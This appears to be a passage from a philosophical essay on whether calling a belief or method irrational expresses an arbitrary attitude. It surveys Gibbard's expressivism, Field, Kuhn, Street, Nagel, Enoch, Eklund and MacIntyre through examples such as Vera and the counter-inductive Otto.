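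One commenter on the essay replied that "should" is usually shorthand for several things at once. When people say that we should follow Bayes' rule, they express approval, but they also claim that the rule will give us accurate beliefs and that accurate beliefs are good for us. A physicist may likewise say that two things happened at the same time, though she knows there is no absolute simultaneity, and nobody accuses her of contradicting herself. On this view, much of what Vera says to Otto is factual, namely that his method has given him false beliefs and that he wants true ones.

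A second commenter distinguished the claim that Bayes' rule is the best way to understand the world, if that is your goal, from the claim that you should follow it whatever your goals are. The commenter considered the first an ordinary factual claim and thought few people in the community would defend the second. Garfinkel answered that even the first often goes beyond the facts. Someone might argue that you should follow Bayes' rule if you want to understand the world, because it leads to the truth given endless experience. You could accept this theorem and still object that life is short and that a more cautious rule would better protect you from large mistakes. The commenter replied that anyone making the argument must also be assuming that the rule works well in the short run, which is another factual claim. That may be so, but the facts about how well each rule works don't determine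 how much accuracy to give up for how much safety.

A third commenter said that people who deny such facts don't become indifferent to induction. They keep using whatever strikes them as a reason, and give up only the idea that everyone must share it. The commenter also challenged Garfinkel's side to explain, without begging the question, what aliens who reject induction are doing wrong. The commenter fairly describes how Vera can carry on reasoning, but on this view she can tell the aliens only that she reasons differently. To say that they are mistaken, she needs a better account of what people do when they call someone irrational.

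### Gibbard on accepting a norm

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard offered an expressivist account of rationality in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Expressivists about rationality hold that when we call a belief rational, we express an attitude and do not describe a fact. According to Gibbard, when you call a belief rational you express your acceptance of norms that permit it, and when you call it irrational you express your acceptance of norms that forbid it. Carter and Chrisman explain in *Is Epistemic Expressivism Incompatible with Inquiry?* (2011) that expressivists ask what kind of thing our evaluations are, not what kind of thing values are.

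Gibbard distinguishes accepting a norm from merely being in its grip. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Many obeyed to the end, though they were distressed and protested. Gibbard suggests that they accepted a norm against hurting people but were in the grip of a norm of doing as one is told. The norms we accept are roughly those we would speak up for in an open discussion, where others can challenge us and point out inconsistencies, and we don't expect this kind of consistency from our taste in ice cream.

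His theory also deals with a logical problem for emotivism. You can say "if Otto is irrational, so is Carl" without booing either of them, and Garfinkel notes that simple emotivist theories have trouble with such complex sentences. Gibbard considers pairs (w, n), where w is a complete description of how the world might be and n is a complete set of norms. Each judgement rules out some of these pairs:

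- "Otto is irrational" rules out every pair in which n permits what Otto believes in w.
- "If Otto is irrational, so is Carl" rules out every pair in which n forbids what Otto believes in w but permits what Carl believes.

If we accept both judgements, only the pairs in which n forbids both men's beliefs remain, so it follows that Carl is irrational. We can draw this conclusion without assuming that one set of norms is the correct one. Critics reply that Gibbard has described which judgements conflict but hasn't explained why the attitudes behind them conflict.

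In later work Gibbard replaced norms with plans. Andrew Sepielli, in a review of *Does Anything Really Matter?*, quotes his slogan: "Thinking what I ought to do is thinking what to do". Suppose Vera drinks tea and Otto drinks coffee. Vera has no objection to drinking coffee if she ever comes to like it, so they don't disagree. They do disagree about the loaf, and Gibbard calls this kind of disagreement "disagreement in plan". Vera thinks that in Otto's position, with his evidence and even his fondness for counter-induction, the thing to believe is that the loaf will nourish her. Otto has the opposite view about the same position, and nobody can consistently hold both.

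Sepielli notes that Gibbard treats this kind of disagreement as primitive, meaning he doesn't explain it by anything more basic. This won't satisfy people who think we can disagree only about facts, but Gibbard argues that we already need the idea to understand how one person thinks over time. If Vera plans on Monday to eat the loaf and rejects the plan on Friday, she has changed her mind, which is different from feeling like tea on Monday and coffee on Friday. We can disagree with other people in the way we disagree with our earlier selves.

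Gibbard thereby preserves the disagreement between Vera and Otto without MacFarlane's relative truth, but he gives up any further fact about which of them is right about what to believe. Otto can call Vera irrational in the same sense. Some critics, including Bruce Russell, say this makes Gibbard's view a kind of relativism, but Sepielli rightly finds their argument unsuccessful. Like Wright's priest, Vera is judging by her norm rather than describing what it implies.

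Gibbard can also distinguish being unreasonable from being wrong. In *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, Kurth discusses Gibbard's claim that people can make innocent mistakes. If you follow the advice of a doctor you have every reason to trust, your plan makes sense, but it is still wrong if she is incompetent. Someone who could only cheer or boo would find it hard to make this distinction.

### Field on better and worse norms

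The American philosopher Hartry Field defends a similar view, which he calls evaluativism. In 2009 he denied that norms for belief are correct or incorrect in any straightforward sense. He holds that some are better than others, but only relative to goals, and he doubts that any are best. Suppose a neighbour of Vera's follows the rule "believe nothing about tomorrow". The rule never gives him a false belief, but it doesn't help him plan for the next day. Another neighbour believes the first thing that comes into his head, so he always has an opinion and is often wrong. Vera's rule avoids both faults. How often each rule leads to error and how many questions it answers are matters of fact, but on Field's view there is no fact about how much avoiding error matters compared with answering questions.

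Field recognises that we have to use norms to collect the facts by which we evaluate norms, but he thinks norms can still evolve rationally, as they did when the villagers learned to prefer their neighbours' calendar. *Epistemology from an Evaluativist Perspective* argues that we can revise even our basic habits of deduction, induction and perception. This makes norms unlike a taste in ice cream, which people don't usually change because of a poor track record. If someone has quite different goals, though, Field can say only that their norms are bad when judged by ours. Otto poses a different problem, because he shares Vera's goals but disagrees about what the record shows.

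In *Expressivism and Convention-Relativism about Epistemic Discourse*, Allan Hazlett rejects absolute facts about what to believe without adopting expressivism. He holds that we speak relative to our conventions when we say that people ought to follow their evidence, much as we do when we say that the fork goes on the left. "Otto is irrational" could then be true whether or not anyone dislikes him. This avoids the Preference step but raises Boghossian's Normativity Problem, since Otto can agree about what our conventions are and still ask what they have to do with him.

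### Is a norm just a strong taste?

Expressivists point to several differences between a strong preference and the attitude they think we express when we call Otto irrational. Felix dislikes coriander, but if he woke up tomorrow enjoying it, he would do nothing wrong by eating it. Vera, however, applies her norm even to cases in which she has stopped accepting it. She says now that if a pill turned her into a counter-inductivist, her beliefs would be irrational, although she would no longer think so. Gibbard contrasts this with what he calls an existential commitment, such as that of a man who resolves to live as a monk but does not think he would be at fault if he had resolved otherwise.

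People also revise their norms in response to reasons. Vera will relax her norm about trusting eyewitnesses if she learns how often they pick out the wrong man, whereas Felix does not need to defend his dislike of coriander and usually couldn't. And people who apply norms make demands on others. Gibbard thinks that someone who calls a belief irrational is asking everyone in the conversation to accept the norms behind the remark. She has to be ready to support it with reasons, or she is merely browbeating them.

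Tastes can meet these tests to some extent. A man disgusted by the idea of eating dogs may think it would be disgusting even if he came to enjoy it, and he may want everyone else to be disgusted too. Music lovers give reasons for their preferences and sometimes change them after listening again. A fanatic does very well on two of the tests, since he condemns in advance the opinions he would hold if he lost his faith, and he makes demands on everybody. Openness to reasons would then have to account for most of the difference between norms and tastes, but Otto is open to what he considers reasons. Judged by these tests alone, the difference seems to be one of degree.

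Norms of belief have a further difference, which seems to be a difference in kind. Joe Carlsmith, who denies that there are objective moral facts, asks why people like him should make their moral views consistent. For example, it seems wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, it seems permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and it seems hard to find a morally important difference between the cases. Believers in moral facts will say that at least one of these three claims must be false. Carlsmith says that for everyone else, ethics resembles drawing a map with no territory. They might answer that they happen to like consistency, as other people like collecting stamps. He finds this answer inadequate because we weigh the things we like against each other, while moral philosophers treat consistency as a fixed requirement.

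Whether beliefs about bread are true depends on the bread. Inconsistent beliefs about it can't all be true, so anyone who wants true beliefs has a reason to avoid them. And if you believe that the loaf is poisonous, you may be wrong whatever you or anyone else prefers. So when we criticise a way of forming beliefs, we can appeal to something other than our attitudes, which Felix can't do to defend his dislike of coriander. But this doesn't show that a particular norm is absolutely correct.

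### Kuhn on taste and judgement

Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, had to defend himself against the charge of reducing science to taste. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he had argued that no proof compels scientists to accept a revolutionary theory, and that no standard is higher than the assent of the relevant community. The philosopher Imre Lakatos complained that this made scientific revolutions a matter for "mob psychology".

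Kuhn answered in "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice", a lecture he gave in 1973. He said that scientists in every period share at least five values:

- accuracy, or agreement with observation;
- consistency, both internal and with other accepted theories;
- scope, or explaining more than the theory was meant to explain;
- simplicity;
- fruitfulness, or leading to new discoveries.

These values guide the choice of a theory without determining it, since scientists can interpret a value differently or weigh the values differently. Copernicus's sun-centred system at first predicted the positions of the planets no better than Ptolemy's, and became clearly more accurate only when Kepler reworked it more than sixty years later. It also conflicted with the physics of the time, which explained why stones fall by placing the earth at the centre of the universe. It was no simpler to calculate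 with, but it explained the main features of the planets' motions with one circle for each planet where Ptolemy needed two. Astronomers therefore had good reason to stay with Ptolemy if they cared most about consistency with physics, or to follow Copernicus if they cared most about this kind of simplicity.

Like Nora and Felix, these astronomers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Kuhn thought this was good for science. If they had all followed a single rule, perhaps nobody would have worked on Copernicus's theory during the decades before it proved successful, or everybody would have dropped the old theory before finding out whether they could repair it.

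Kuhn denied that scientists' choices between theories were matters of taste. Suppose you come out of a cinema and say that you enjoyed the film, though it was a potboiler. Unless you are lying, your friends can't dispute that you enjoyed it. But they can dispute that it was a potboiler, and you may argue all night, comparing it with better films and revealing how you judge them, and still not agree. Kuhn thought that scientists' choices were judgements of this kind, which call for reasons in a way that a report of enjoyment does not.

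This is a good answer to Lakatos, because scientists who debate accuracy and scope are not acting like a mob. It shows that people can have serious, reasoned disagreements even when no rule settles them. But Kuhn's scientists can have these debates because they share the five values, even if they weigh them differently. In 1983 he added that someone who ignored such values in choosing theories would not be doing science at all. That may be true, but it need not trouble someone who doesn't care about doing science.

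### Coherent eccentrics

The hardest cases for anyone who rejects absolute standards are people whose values differ from ours but are perfectly coherent. Gibbard imagined a coherent anorexic, a woman who would rather starve to death than have a body plump enough to keep her alive. She has her facts right, and further reflection would not change her mind. (Many real patients, by contrast, misjudge their own size or badly want to recover.) The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt just as much as it would on any other day.

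The American philosopher Sharon Street holds that what a person has reason to do depends on their evaluative standpoint, meaning everything they value or take to be a reason. Selim Berker's lecture handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) explains that, roughly, something is a reason for you if your judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgements about reasons. Suppose you think you must get to Rome immediately and know that you can only get there by plane. Street thinks you could not, in full awareness, also judge that you have no reason to take a plane. On her view, if you haven't realised that flying is the only way, you still have a reason to fly, even if you think you don't.

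People can therefore be badly wrong by their own standards. Berker describes Beth, who is about to eat a bowl of chilli, unaware that it contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. She values both the chilli and a long life. Street would give priority to whichever Beth values more strongly and more centrally, so Beth has conclusive reason not to eat the chilli. When we tell her this, we are not stating our own preference, since we could say the same even if we disliked her.

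Berker doubts that Street can get this far without making a substantive assumption about reasons. Suppose Vera judges that Otto must get to Rome and that he can only get there by plane. According to her judgements, he has a reason to fly, but it doesn't follow that he really has one. If Vera's judgements don't settle Otto's reasons, we need to explain why they settle her own. Street answers that, in an important sense, a person is what she values most deeply. Berker replies that even if this is right, the claim that your identity determines your reasons is itself a claim about reasons. It also seems to apply to everybody, whatever they value, so it looks rather like an absolute standard.

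If the anorexic really is coherent, Street's theory implies that she has no reason to eat. We may grieve for her and try to stop her, but we can't truthfully say that she is making a mistake. The same goes for an imaginary Caligula who coherently values torture. A commenter on exapologist's post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) reports that Street separates moral reasons from what a person has reason to do overall. We might then call Caligula wicked without calling him irrational.

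Street also argued that the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays looks less irrational once we imagine him in detail. The philosopher Richard Chappell discusses her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). If the man starts to mind the pain when Tuesday comes, his earlier self was acting against the interests of his Tuesday self. If he stays indifferent on the day, he may be like a Buddhist monk who walks calmly over hot coals, and it makes sense for him to schedule an operation for a day when pain won't upset him.

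Chappell replies that the calm man is just avoiding suffering, as most of us do. To test whether he is really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, we should offer him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. On the Tuesday, we would trick him into thinking it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said. This is a good reply to the defence based on calmness, but Street can accept the choice of Tuesday, just as she accepts that the coherent anorexic has no reason to eat.

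On Gibbard's theory, we can call the man irrational because we accept a norm against ignoring agony just because it falls on a particular day, and we apply that norm to anyone with his attitudes, including ourselves if we ever acquire them. This is different from disliking how he lives, since most of us dislike some people's lives without thinking them irrational, and are fond of some people who are irrational. But nothing he knows or values would lead him to agree with us. Whether that makes our criticism empty depends on whether we criticise people only to show them something they could come to accept. We also criticise people to warn others and to decide how to live ourselves.

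Street extends her theory to reasons for belief. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that this is inconsistent with her claim that the theory is true from every standpoint. The extension also seems to imply that Otto, if he is fully coherent, has reason to expect the next loaf to poison him. But unlike Parfit's man, who could go through life without a single false belief, Otto is wrong about his breakfast every morning, and he would be wrong even if everyone approved of the way he thinks.

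## Would objective standards or shared goals remove the arbitrariness?

Otto is wrong about bread whatever anyone thinks, and many philosophers want to say that he also reasons badly, whatever anyone thinks of his methods. The arbitrariness argument depends on the assumption that only such a fact about reasoning could make "irrational" more than a complaint. Thomas Nagel, Terence Cuneo and David Enoch have argued that there are such facts. Even if they are right, it's a further question whether those facts would remove the arbitrariness.

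### Reasons against reason

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argues in *The Last Word* (1997) that we cannot step outside reason to judge it. Suppose a sociologist tells Vera that she trusts induction only because people in her society do. If she asks why she should believe this, he will cite surveys or describe societies where people reason differently, and expect her to weigh this evidence. Critics object that using reason to defend reason begs the question. Nagel replies that there is no alternative, because considerations against a type of reasoning "are inevitably attempts to offer reasons against it". He concludes that we submit to an order of reasons rather than create it.

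This works against someone who wants to criticise all reasoning without doing any, but Otto gives reasons for counter-induction and expects Vera to listen. In *One or Two Dogmas of Objectivism*, the British philosopher A. W. Moore makes a related point about what Nagel means by a way of thinking. If the phrase covers whatever anyone might use to consider a question, we can't do without it, but two people could share a way of thinking in this sense and disagree about every particular standard. If it means something narrower, such as classical logic, we may be able to do without it, because a classical logician could use a rival logic to discuss whether his own is objective.

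In *Review of Thomas Nagel, The Last Word*, Simon Blackburn accepts that Nagel wins many of these arguments. Suppose Vera says that drug trials are more reliable when neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug, and someone answers "that's just us". Vera wins, because there is no better way to run a trial, but the argument she has won is about drug trials. We can go from a claim to "it is true", then to "it is really a fact", and then to "it is a fact about an independent order of reasons". Blackburn calls this Ramsey's ladder, and holds that it lies flat on the ground, so the view is the same from the top as from the bottom. He thinks Nagel walks along it and then announces a better view. If Blackburn is right, Vera can keep all her ordinary criticisms of other people's methods, but winning these arguments doesn't establish an absolute standard.

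### Reasons for belief and reasons for action

Many people who doubt that there are moral facts still think that evidence gives us reasons for belief. Terence Cuneo, an American philosopher, argued in *The Normative Web* (2007) that this position is unstable. In outline:

1. If there are no objective moral facts, there are no objective facts about what we have reason to believe.
2. There are objective facts about what we have reason to believe.
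3. So there are objective moral facts.

The first premise rests on a similarity between moral facts and evidence. Moral facts seem strange because they would bind people whatever they want. A torturer who enjoys his work, for example, would still have a reason to stop. Evidence seems to bind people in the same way. A father who can't bear to think his son guilty still has a reason to believe he is if the evidence is strong enough. Cuneo argues that denying the second premise is self-defeating, since someone who says there are no reasons to believe anything can't offer a reason to believe that.

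A relativist about rationality rejects the second premise, so the charge of self-defeat matters most here. Christopher Cowie's *Morality and Epistemic Judgement* suggests a way to avoid it, because he denies that evidence is a normative notion. On his view, someone who calls feathers evidence of a fox is making a claim about feathers and foxes, not about what anyone ought to think. If so, a person can say that the evidence makes it likely that there are no reasons for belief, without adding that anyone has a reason to believe this. Listeners can check his claim about the evidence as they would any other.

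Chris Heathwood attacks the first premise. He thinks that we can reduce facts about reasons for belief to ordinary facts, but that we can't do this with moral facts. If we know that an act will produce the most pleasure, we can still sensibly ask whether it is right. On his view, once we know that someone's evidence makes a claim likely, we can't sensibly ask whether they have reason to believe it. *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity* defends Cuneo's argument against him. The case of Ann and Carl also shows that the reduction is incomplete. They watched the same thousand coin tosses, which made heads likely given her prior and unlikely given his, so "likely on the evidence" states an ordinary fact only once we have settled on a prior.

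### What deliberation assumes

The philosopher David Enoch starts from the experience of making a decision. *Realism and Rationality* quotes his example of a law student who has lost her enthusiasm for law and wonders whether to study philosophy. She asks which would make her happier, how much each pays, and how much weight to give her father's disappointment. After answering these questions, she still asks what it makes most sense for her to do. Enoch thinks she assumes that some answers are better than others, and that she is trying to discover the best one rather than invent it.

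In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, Enoch argues that we are justified in believing in truths about what we should do because we can't deliberate without them. He compares this with our belief in electrons, which is justified because our best explanations need them.

Alex Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, rejects the comparison. One reason to doubt it is that we may be unable to deliberate without assuming something false. Perhaps nobody can make a decision without assuming that she has free will that escapes physical causes, and yet nobody has it. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, bases the argument on inquiry instead, and holds that we are justified in believing in such truths because creatures like us need to believe in them to inquire successfully. This brings the argument closer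 to rational belief, but a useful belief can still be false.

Enoch's description fits decisions better than beliefs. Nora usually asks whether Jack did it, not what she should believe about him, and in asking this she assumes only that he either did or didn't. The question of what she should believe comes up when she and Felix disagree about how to read the evidence. Even then, they can make some progress by finding out which kinds of evidence have misled juries before.

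### Rational and rational*

Even so, suppose there is an absolute standard that requires everyone to reason by induction. Otto's people follow a different notion and call a belief "rational*" when it conforms to counter-induction. Vera's belief that the loaf will nourish her is rational but not rational*, while Otto's belief is rational* but not rational. They both know all this. She says he ought to believe what is rational, he says she ought* to believe what is rational*, and neither says anything false.

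Strawson's account of "reasonable" faced a similar problem with the word "otsonable". But Strawson could appeal only to the meaning of a word, whereas Vera can now appeal to an absolute fact, and that doesn't seem to help her.

Eklund's *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026) sets out this problem for "ought" in general, as did his earlier book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Eklund imagines a community that uses "ought*" to guide action just as we use "ought", but applies it to different actions. If we say that there are reasons to do what we ought to do, they can say that there are reasons* to do what they ought* to do. Tristram McPherson calls this an "alarming symmetry".

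Calling our concept of rationality privileged doesn't settle which concept to live by. If "privileged" means "the one we ought to use", the other community's concept is privileged too, in that community's sense of "ought". If it means something purely descriptive, such as "the simplest", someone choosing between the concepts can ask why simplicity should decide the matter, and the other community can propose a different description.

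Eklund concludes that many realists want more than objective truths about what we ought to do. He calls someone who believes only in such truths a mere realist, and a mere realist can accept truths about "ought*" too. An ardent realist also wants reality itself to favour some actions over others. Eklund doubts that anyone can say what this favouring would be, and he suspects there is no further question about which concept is the right one. People who hope an absolute standard will show that Otto is worse, and not just different, are ardent realists in his sense.

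One could respond that such rival concepts are impossible. If the way people use a word to guide themselves determines what it refers to, then Otto's word refers to rationality, just as ours does, and he is mistaken about which beliefs are rational. But it is hard to see how a word's role in guiding people could determine what it refers to. Even if it could, another community might have concepts that are not exact counterparts of ours and that guide its members slightly differently, and we could still wonder whose concepts to use.

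Some expressivists think they can do better. Camil Golub argues that we can make an ordinary case that our "ought" claims are true and the other community's are false, and that this is all it takes for reality to favour ours. Eklund replies that we still need to know why ours would be the true ones. If the way the world is explains this, a realist can give the same explanation.

Matt Bedke's review *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2019) suggests that ardent realists should look instead at how normative truths seem to us to have authority built into them. They do seem that way to many people, but rationality* might seem just as authoritative to people who grew up with it.

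Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, applies the problem to a recent defence of realism. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson argues that we know many truths about value that don't depend on our minds. Clarke-Doane agrees, but thinks that such knowledge can't settle what to do. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five but ought* to let the five die, where "ought*" is an alternative to "ought". Two communities that knew everything about both concepts would agree on the facts but would still have to decide whether to kill the one person.

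Williamson suggests that one community's concepts might be more natural, meaning that they follow the world's real divisions more closely. Clarke-Doane answers with an example of Eklund's, in which two communities call different foods "tasty" and all the foods one of them likes happen to contain a certain chemical element. That community's word marks a more natural division, but nobody would infer that the community has better taste. Natural divisions do seem more relevant to prediction than to food, because Greta will make wrong predictions with "hails" if how coins land doesn't depend on how often anyone has tossed them. But that point is about which predictions come true, and it doesn't depend on an absolute standard.

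One might also say that knowing what you ought to do is just having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if this is a factual claim about settling, then settling will have a twin too. If it expresses a commitment, then it is the commitment, not the knowledge, that closes the question, which is close to Gibbard's view. Clarke-Doane adds that we may not need such knowledge. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that she herself can swim, but she doesn't also need to check that helping would be good.

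The symmetry is less complete for belief than for action. Clarke-Doane's communities can agree about everything that will happen if they kill the one, whereas Vera and Otto disagree about what will happen at breakfast, because Otto expects to die. If he wants to know whether he will die, Vera can discuss what is true without using the word "rational".

### Why be an agent?

This appeal to truth would be stronger if nobody could reject it. In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) describes constitutivism, a family of views that try to ground norms in what it is to act or to be an agent. On Christine Korsgaard's version, to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, and the principles of practical reason describe how to do so. David Velleman holds that agents aim to make sense of what they are doing, so a reason for an action is something that would make it intelligible to the agent. One can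 say something similar about belief. If a man tells you that it's raining but that he has no interest in whether this is true, you may doubt that he has a belief about the weather.

Enoch objects that such a person can accept the classification and not care. Someone who moves chess pieces with no interest in checkmate may not be playing chess, but he can say that he is playing "shmess" and ask why he should change games. Similarly, a "shmagent", who is as similar to an agent as possible but lacks the aim that agents are supposed to have, can accept that he is not really an agent and ask why he should be one.

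Constitutivists reply that a chess player can stop playing, whereas nobody can stop being an agent, and that anyone who asks for a reason is already acting as one. This reply resembles Nagel's argument and has much the same weakness. A prisoner forced to play chess every day for the rest of his life can't escape the game, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to want to win. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of such norms comes from.

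*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* gives a better reply by arguing that agents can have reasons because of what they are, even if there is no reason to be an agent. A woman may have had no particular reason to become a mother and still have every reason to feed her child. This makes Enoch's question much less troubling. But an aim at truth, whatever its authority, rules out less than one might hope. It may exclude people who would knowingly believe whatever comforts them, but not Otto, who wants the truth about the loaf but uses a terrible method to find it.

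### Truth as a goal

Perhaps judgements of irrationality need no authority beyond the goals people already have. The American philosopher W. V. Quine called the normative part of epistemology "the technology of truth-seeking". Brössel, Eder and Huber quote this remark in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013), where they defend a view of this kind. An engineer says that a bridge ought to have thicker cables because thin ones will snap under the load, not out of personal taste. Likewise, when Anna says that you ought to check the station board, she can mean that people who check it are more often right about the trains.

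Sankey answers the relativist by starting, as the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm did, with particular things we know, such as that there is a loaf on the table, and not with a criterion that we would first have to defend. We can then investigate which standards lead to the truth, as we investigate anything else. The investigation has to rely on some standards, so it doesn't escape Circularity. Sankey's approach can still defend one method against another when the two sides can agree on what happened, as the villagers did when they compared the old man's memory with their neighbours' calendar.

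The account also has to explain why anyone should have truth as a goal. Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, discuss Hilary Kornblith's answer from 1993. He argued that anyone who wants anything at all has a reason to care about truth, since we pursue all our goals better with true beliefs than with false ones.

Stephen Stich challenged this idea in *The Fragmentation of Reason*. In his example, Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7.45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had wrongly believed that it left at 8.45, he would have missed it and lived. Stich also argued that truth is only one of many ways of matching beliefs with states of the world, and that we care about it rather than an alternative, "truth*", largely because we inherited it.

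Harry's example can't be turned into a policy, because to benefit from false beliefs about departure times, you would need true beliefs about which planes are going to crash. The possibility of truth* is harder to dismiss, and it is much the same problem as Eklund's. But it matters only where people aim at different things, so it doesn't affect Otto and Vera, who both want to know whether the bread will kill them.

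Thomas Kelly raised a different objection in 2003, that evidence gives reasons for belief even to people who lack the goal. In a version that Hannon and Woodard describe, Max is looking forward to the last episode of his favourite series when a colleague shouts that Lucia dies. Max would much rather not know, but he now has an excellent reason to believe that she dies, and he would be irrational to go on believing that she survives. In *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, Worsnip gives the example of coming across strong evidence that there are 5,327 unicycles in Mexico City. You then have a reason to believe it, even though no goal of yours depends on it. A general goal of believing truths would not explain this, because it would implausibly also give you a reason to go out and count the unicycles.

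Some defenders of the goal-based account reply that following the evidence is a good general rule, which still applies when it does us no good. Hannon and Woodard compare this to following a map because it is usually right, even in a place where you have reason to think it is wrong. They appeal instead to goals that we share. We all depend on what other people tell us, and testimony is more reliable if everyone follows the same norms of belief, whether or not they care about the question at hand. On this view, Max is like a driver who has to stop at a red light on an empty road.

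Another reply is that "epistemically ought" just means "ought, if the goal is truth". Worsnip answers that we can equally well define "counter-epistemically ought" for somebody whose only goal is to believe falsehoods. If Max can ignore what he counter-epistemically ought to believe, we need to know why he can't also ignore what he epistemically ought to believe.

Worsnip raises a further difficulty by imagining an angel who offers to make you infallible about everything else if you believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The belief would serve your goal of having true beliefs extremely well, but it would still be irrational, even if it made sense to try to acquire it.

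Worsnip thinks evidence gives us reasons because it makes a belief fitting, just as a tiger's bared teeth make fear fitting. Fear is still fitting even if tigers can smell it, which may make being afraid the worst thing you can do. He adds that the goal-based account is no less mysterious than his own, because it explains our reasons to follow evidence by assuming that we have reasons to do what serves our goals, and that assumption needs explaining as much as the claim about evidence does.

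This describes well how we respond to evidence, since Max doesn't consult his goals before he believes his colleague. But it has the usual weakness as a defence of absolute standards, because Otto's people could call their beliefs fitting*. A defender of the goal-based account can also give up the assumption that Worsnip finds mysterious. Vera can tell Otto that his method won't get him what he wants without saying anything about what he has reason to do.

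### What each proposal would remove

Ben's brother first distrusted a coin because he dislikes the face on it. His reason is irrelevant in the ordinary sense, since he wants to predict the tosses and the face doesn't affect how the coin lands. Ann can point this out without an absolute standard, and he would have to agree even if she dislikes him. The goal-based account thus removes the kind of arbitrariness that the Arbitrariness step depends on, at least for people who want true beliefs and can agree on what is relevant to them.

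An absolute standard would not remove the arbitrariness by itself. Suppose one exists, and a woman follows it because she picked it by tossing a coin. Her standard would be correct, but she would be following it for an irrelevant reason. The existence of an absolute standard would make it false that rival systems are all equally good, which is a real gain against Parity. But she still couldn't tell from this that hers was the correct one, and Otto could still ask why he should be rational rather than rational*. If belief by its nature aims at truth, he can't easily ask why his beliefs should aim at truth, but that aim doesn't settle whether to use his method or Vera's.

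None of these proposals makes our standards any less contingent. Anna could still have had a different flatmate, and it would not have mattered much. The goal-based account also leaves open how to weigh the risk of error against the risk of having no opinion, which Field thought no fact could settle. Nor does it tell us what to say to someone who would rather be comforted than right. We can tell him what he is likely to lose by holding his beliefs. If he understands the loss and accepts it, an absolute standard would let us add that he is irrational, but it would give him no more reason, by his own standards, to care.

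## Judging people whose standards differ, including people called mad

Even if calling a man irrational gives him no reason, by his own standards, to change his mind, those standards may still count against his belief. Russell's man who thinks he is a poached egg can probably pick out the eggs on a breakfast tray by size, shape and colour, as everyone else does. Judged by the same method, he is not an egg. Someone who points this out is applying the man's own standard and doesn't need an absolute one.

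### Criticism from within

The egg man might answer that he is an unusual egg, one that looks like a man and remembers going to school. But suppose the patient in the next bed says he is a teapot without a spout. If the egg man laughs at this, he is rejecting the same kind of excuse he has just made for himself.

In 1959, at a state hospital in Ypsilanti, Michigan, the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three patients who each believed that he was Christ. Rokeach hoped that meeting rivals would shake their beliefs. As he recounts in *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti* (1964), each man explained the other two away. Clyde said that they were not really alive and that machines inside them did the talking. Joseph said that being patients in a mental hospital proved they were insane. He was a patient there too, so by his own rule he was also insane. After two years, none of them had given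 up his delusions.

Criticism from within can therefore be correct without persuading anyone. It can also be mistaken if the critic misidentifies the other person's standards, as Evans-Pritchard perhaps did when he pressed the Azande about inherited witchcraft. And a person may have a good reason to make an exception. Joseph could have replied that his case was different, but he would have needed to cite a difference he would accept as relevant if Clyde cited it.

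### How a tradition can lose by its own standards

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre extended this kind of criticism to whole traditions. In *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, Lutz (2019) traces the idea through four decades of MacIntyre's work. MacIntyre holds that we learn to reason within some tradition and cannot judge between traditions from outside all of them. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he wrote that there are "rationalities rather than rationality". But he denied that this makes him a relativist, because a tradition can fail by its own standards.

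MacIntyre calls such a failure an epistemological crisis. People in a crisis find that their way of understanding things no longer makes sense of their experience. To get out of it, they have to solve the problem, explain why their earlier view ran into it, and show how the solution fits with the rest of their tradition. Sometimes they can't do this, but a rival tradition can explain what went wrong and why they couldn't fix it. MacIntyre thinks they then have reason, by their own standards, to accept that the rival is better.

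Suppose the old man who predicts the villagers' spring floods expects them at every twelfth new moon. Twelve moons take about 354 days, so his date falls about eleven days earlier each year, and after three years it is about a month early. The villagers say the river is late. Their neighbours, who count the days of the solar year, predict the floods more accurately. They can also explain why the old man was nearly right at first and why his error grows by the same amount each year. If the villagers have long wondered why the floods come late, the neighbours have answered a question that the villagers themselves considered important.

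Even people who find a way out of a crisis should remain cautious. MacIntyre contrasts Hamlet, who learns that his whole way of interpreting events may be at fault, with Jane Austen's Emma, who discovers that she was wrong and moves straight to a new certainty. He complains that philosophers have usually been like Emma. In his view, we can never justifiably claim to have become fully rational.

Many critics object that MacIntyre's theory either contradicts his view of rationality or relies on the standards of his own tradition. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015) argues that this objection is mistaken. MacIntyre can answer part of it by saying that the villagers need only their own standards to see that they have lost. But his account assumes that people care about explaining their failures, and a tradition whose members did not care would never lose in this way.

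The account also fails for a fully coherent reasoner such as Otto or Carl. Otto expects a method that failed last time to work next time, so his failures don't put him in a crisis. We can imagine an equally coherent egg man who trusts his eyes about everything except who is an egg, and readily accepts that his neighbour is a teapot. We could still truly say that he is not an egg, but we could not show that he had broken one of his own rules.

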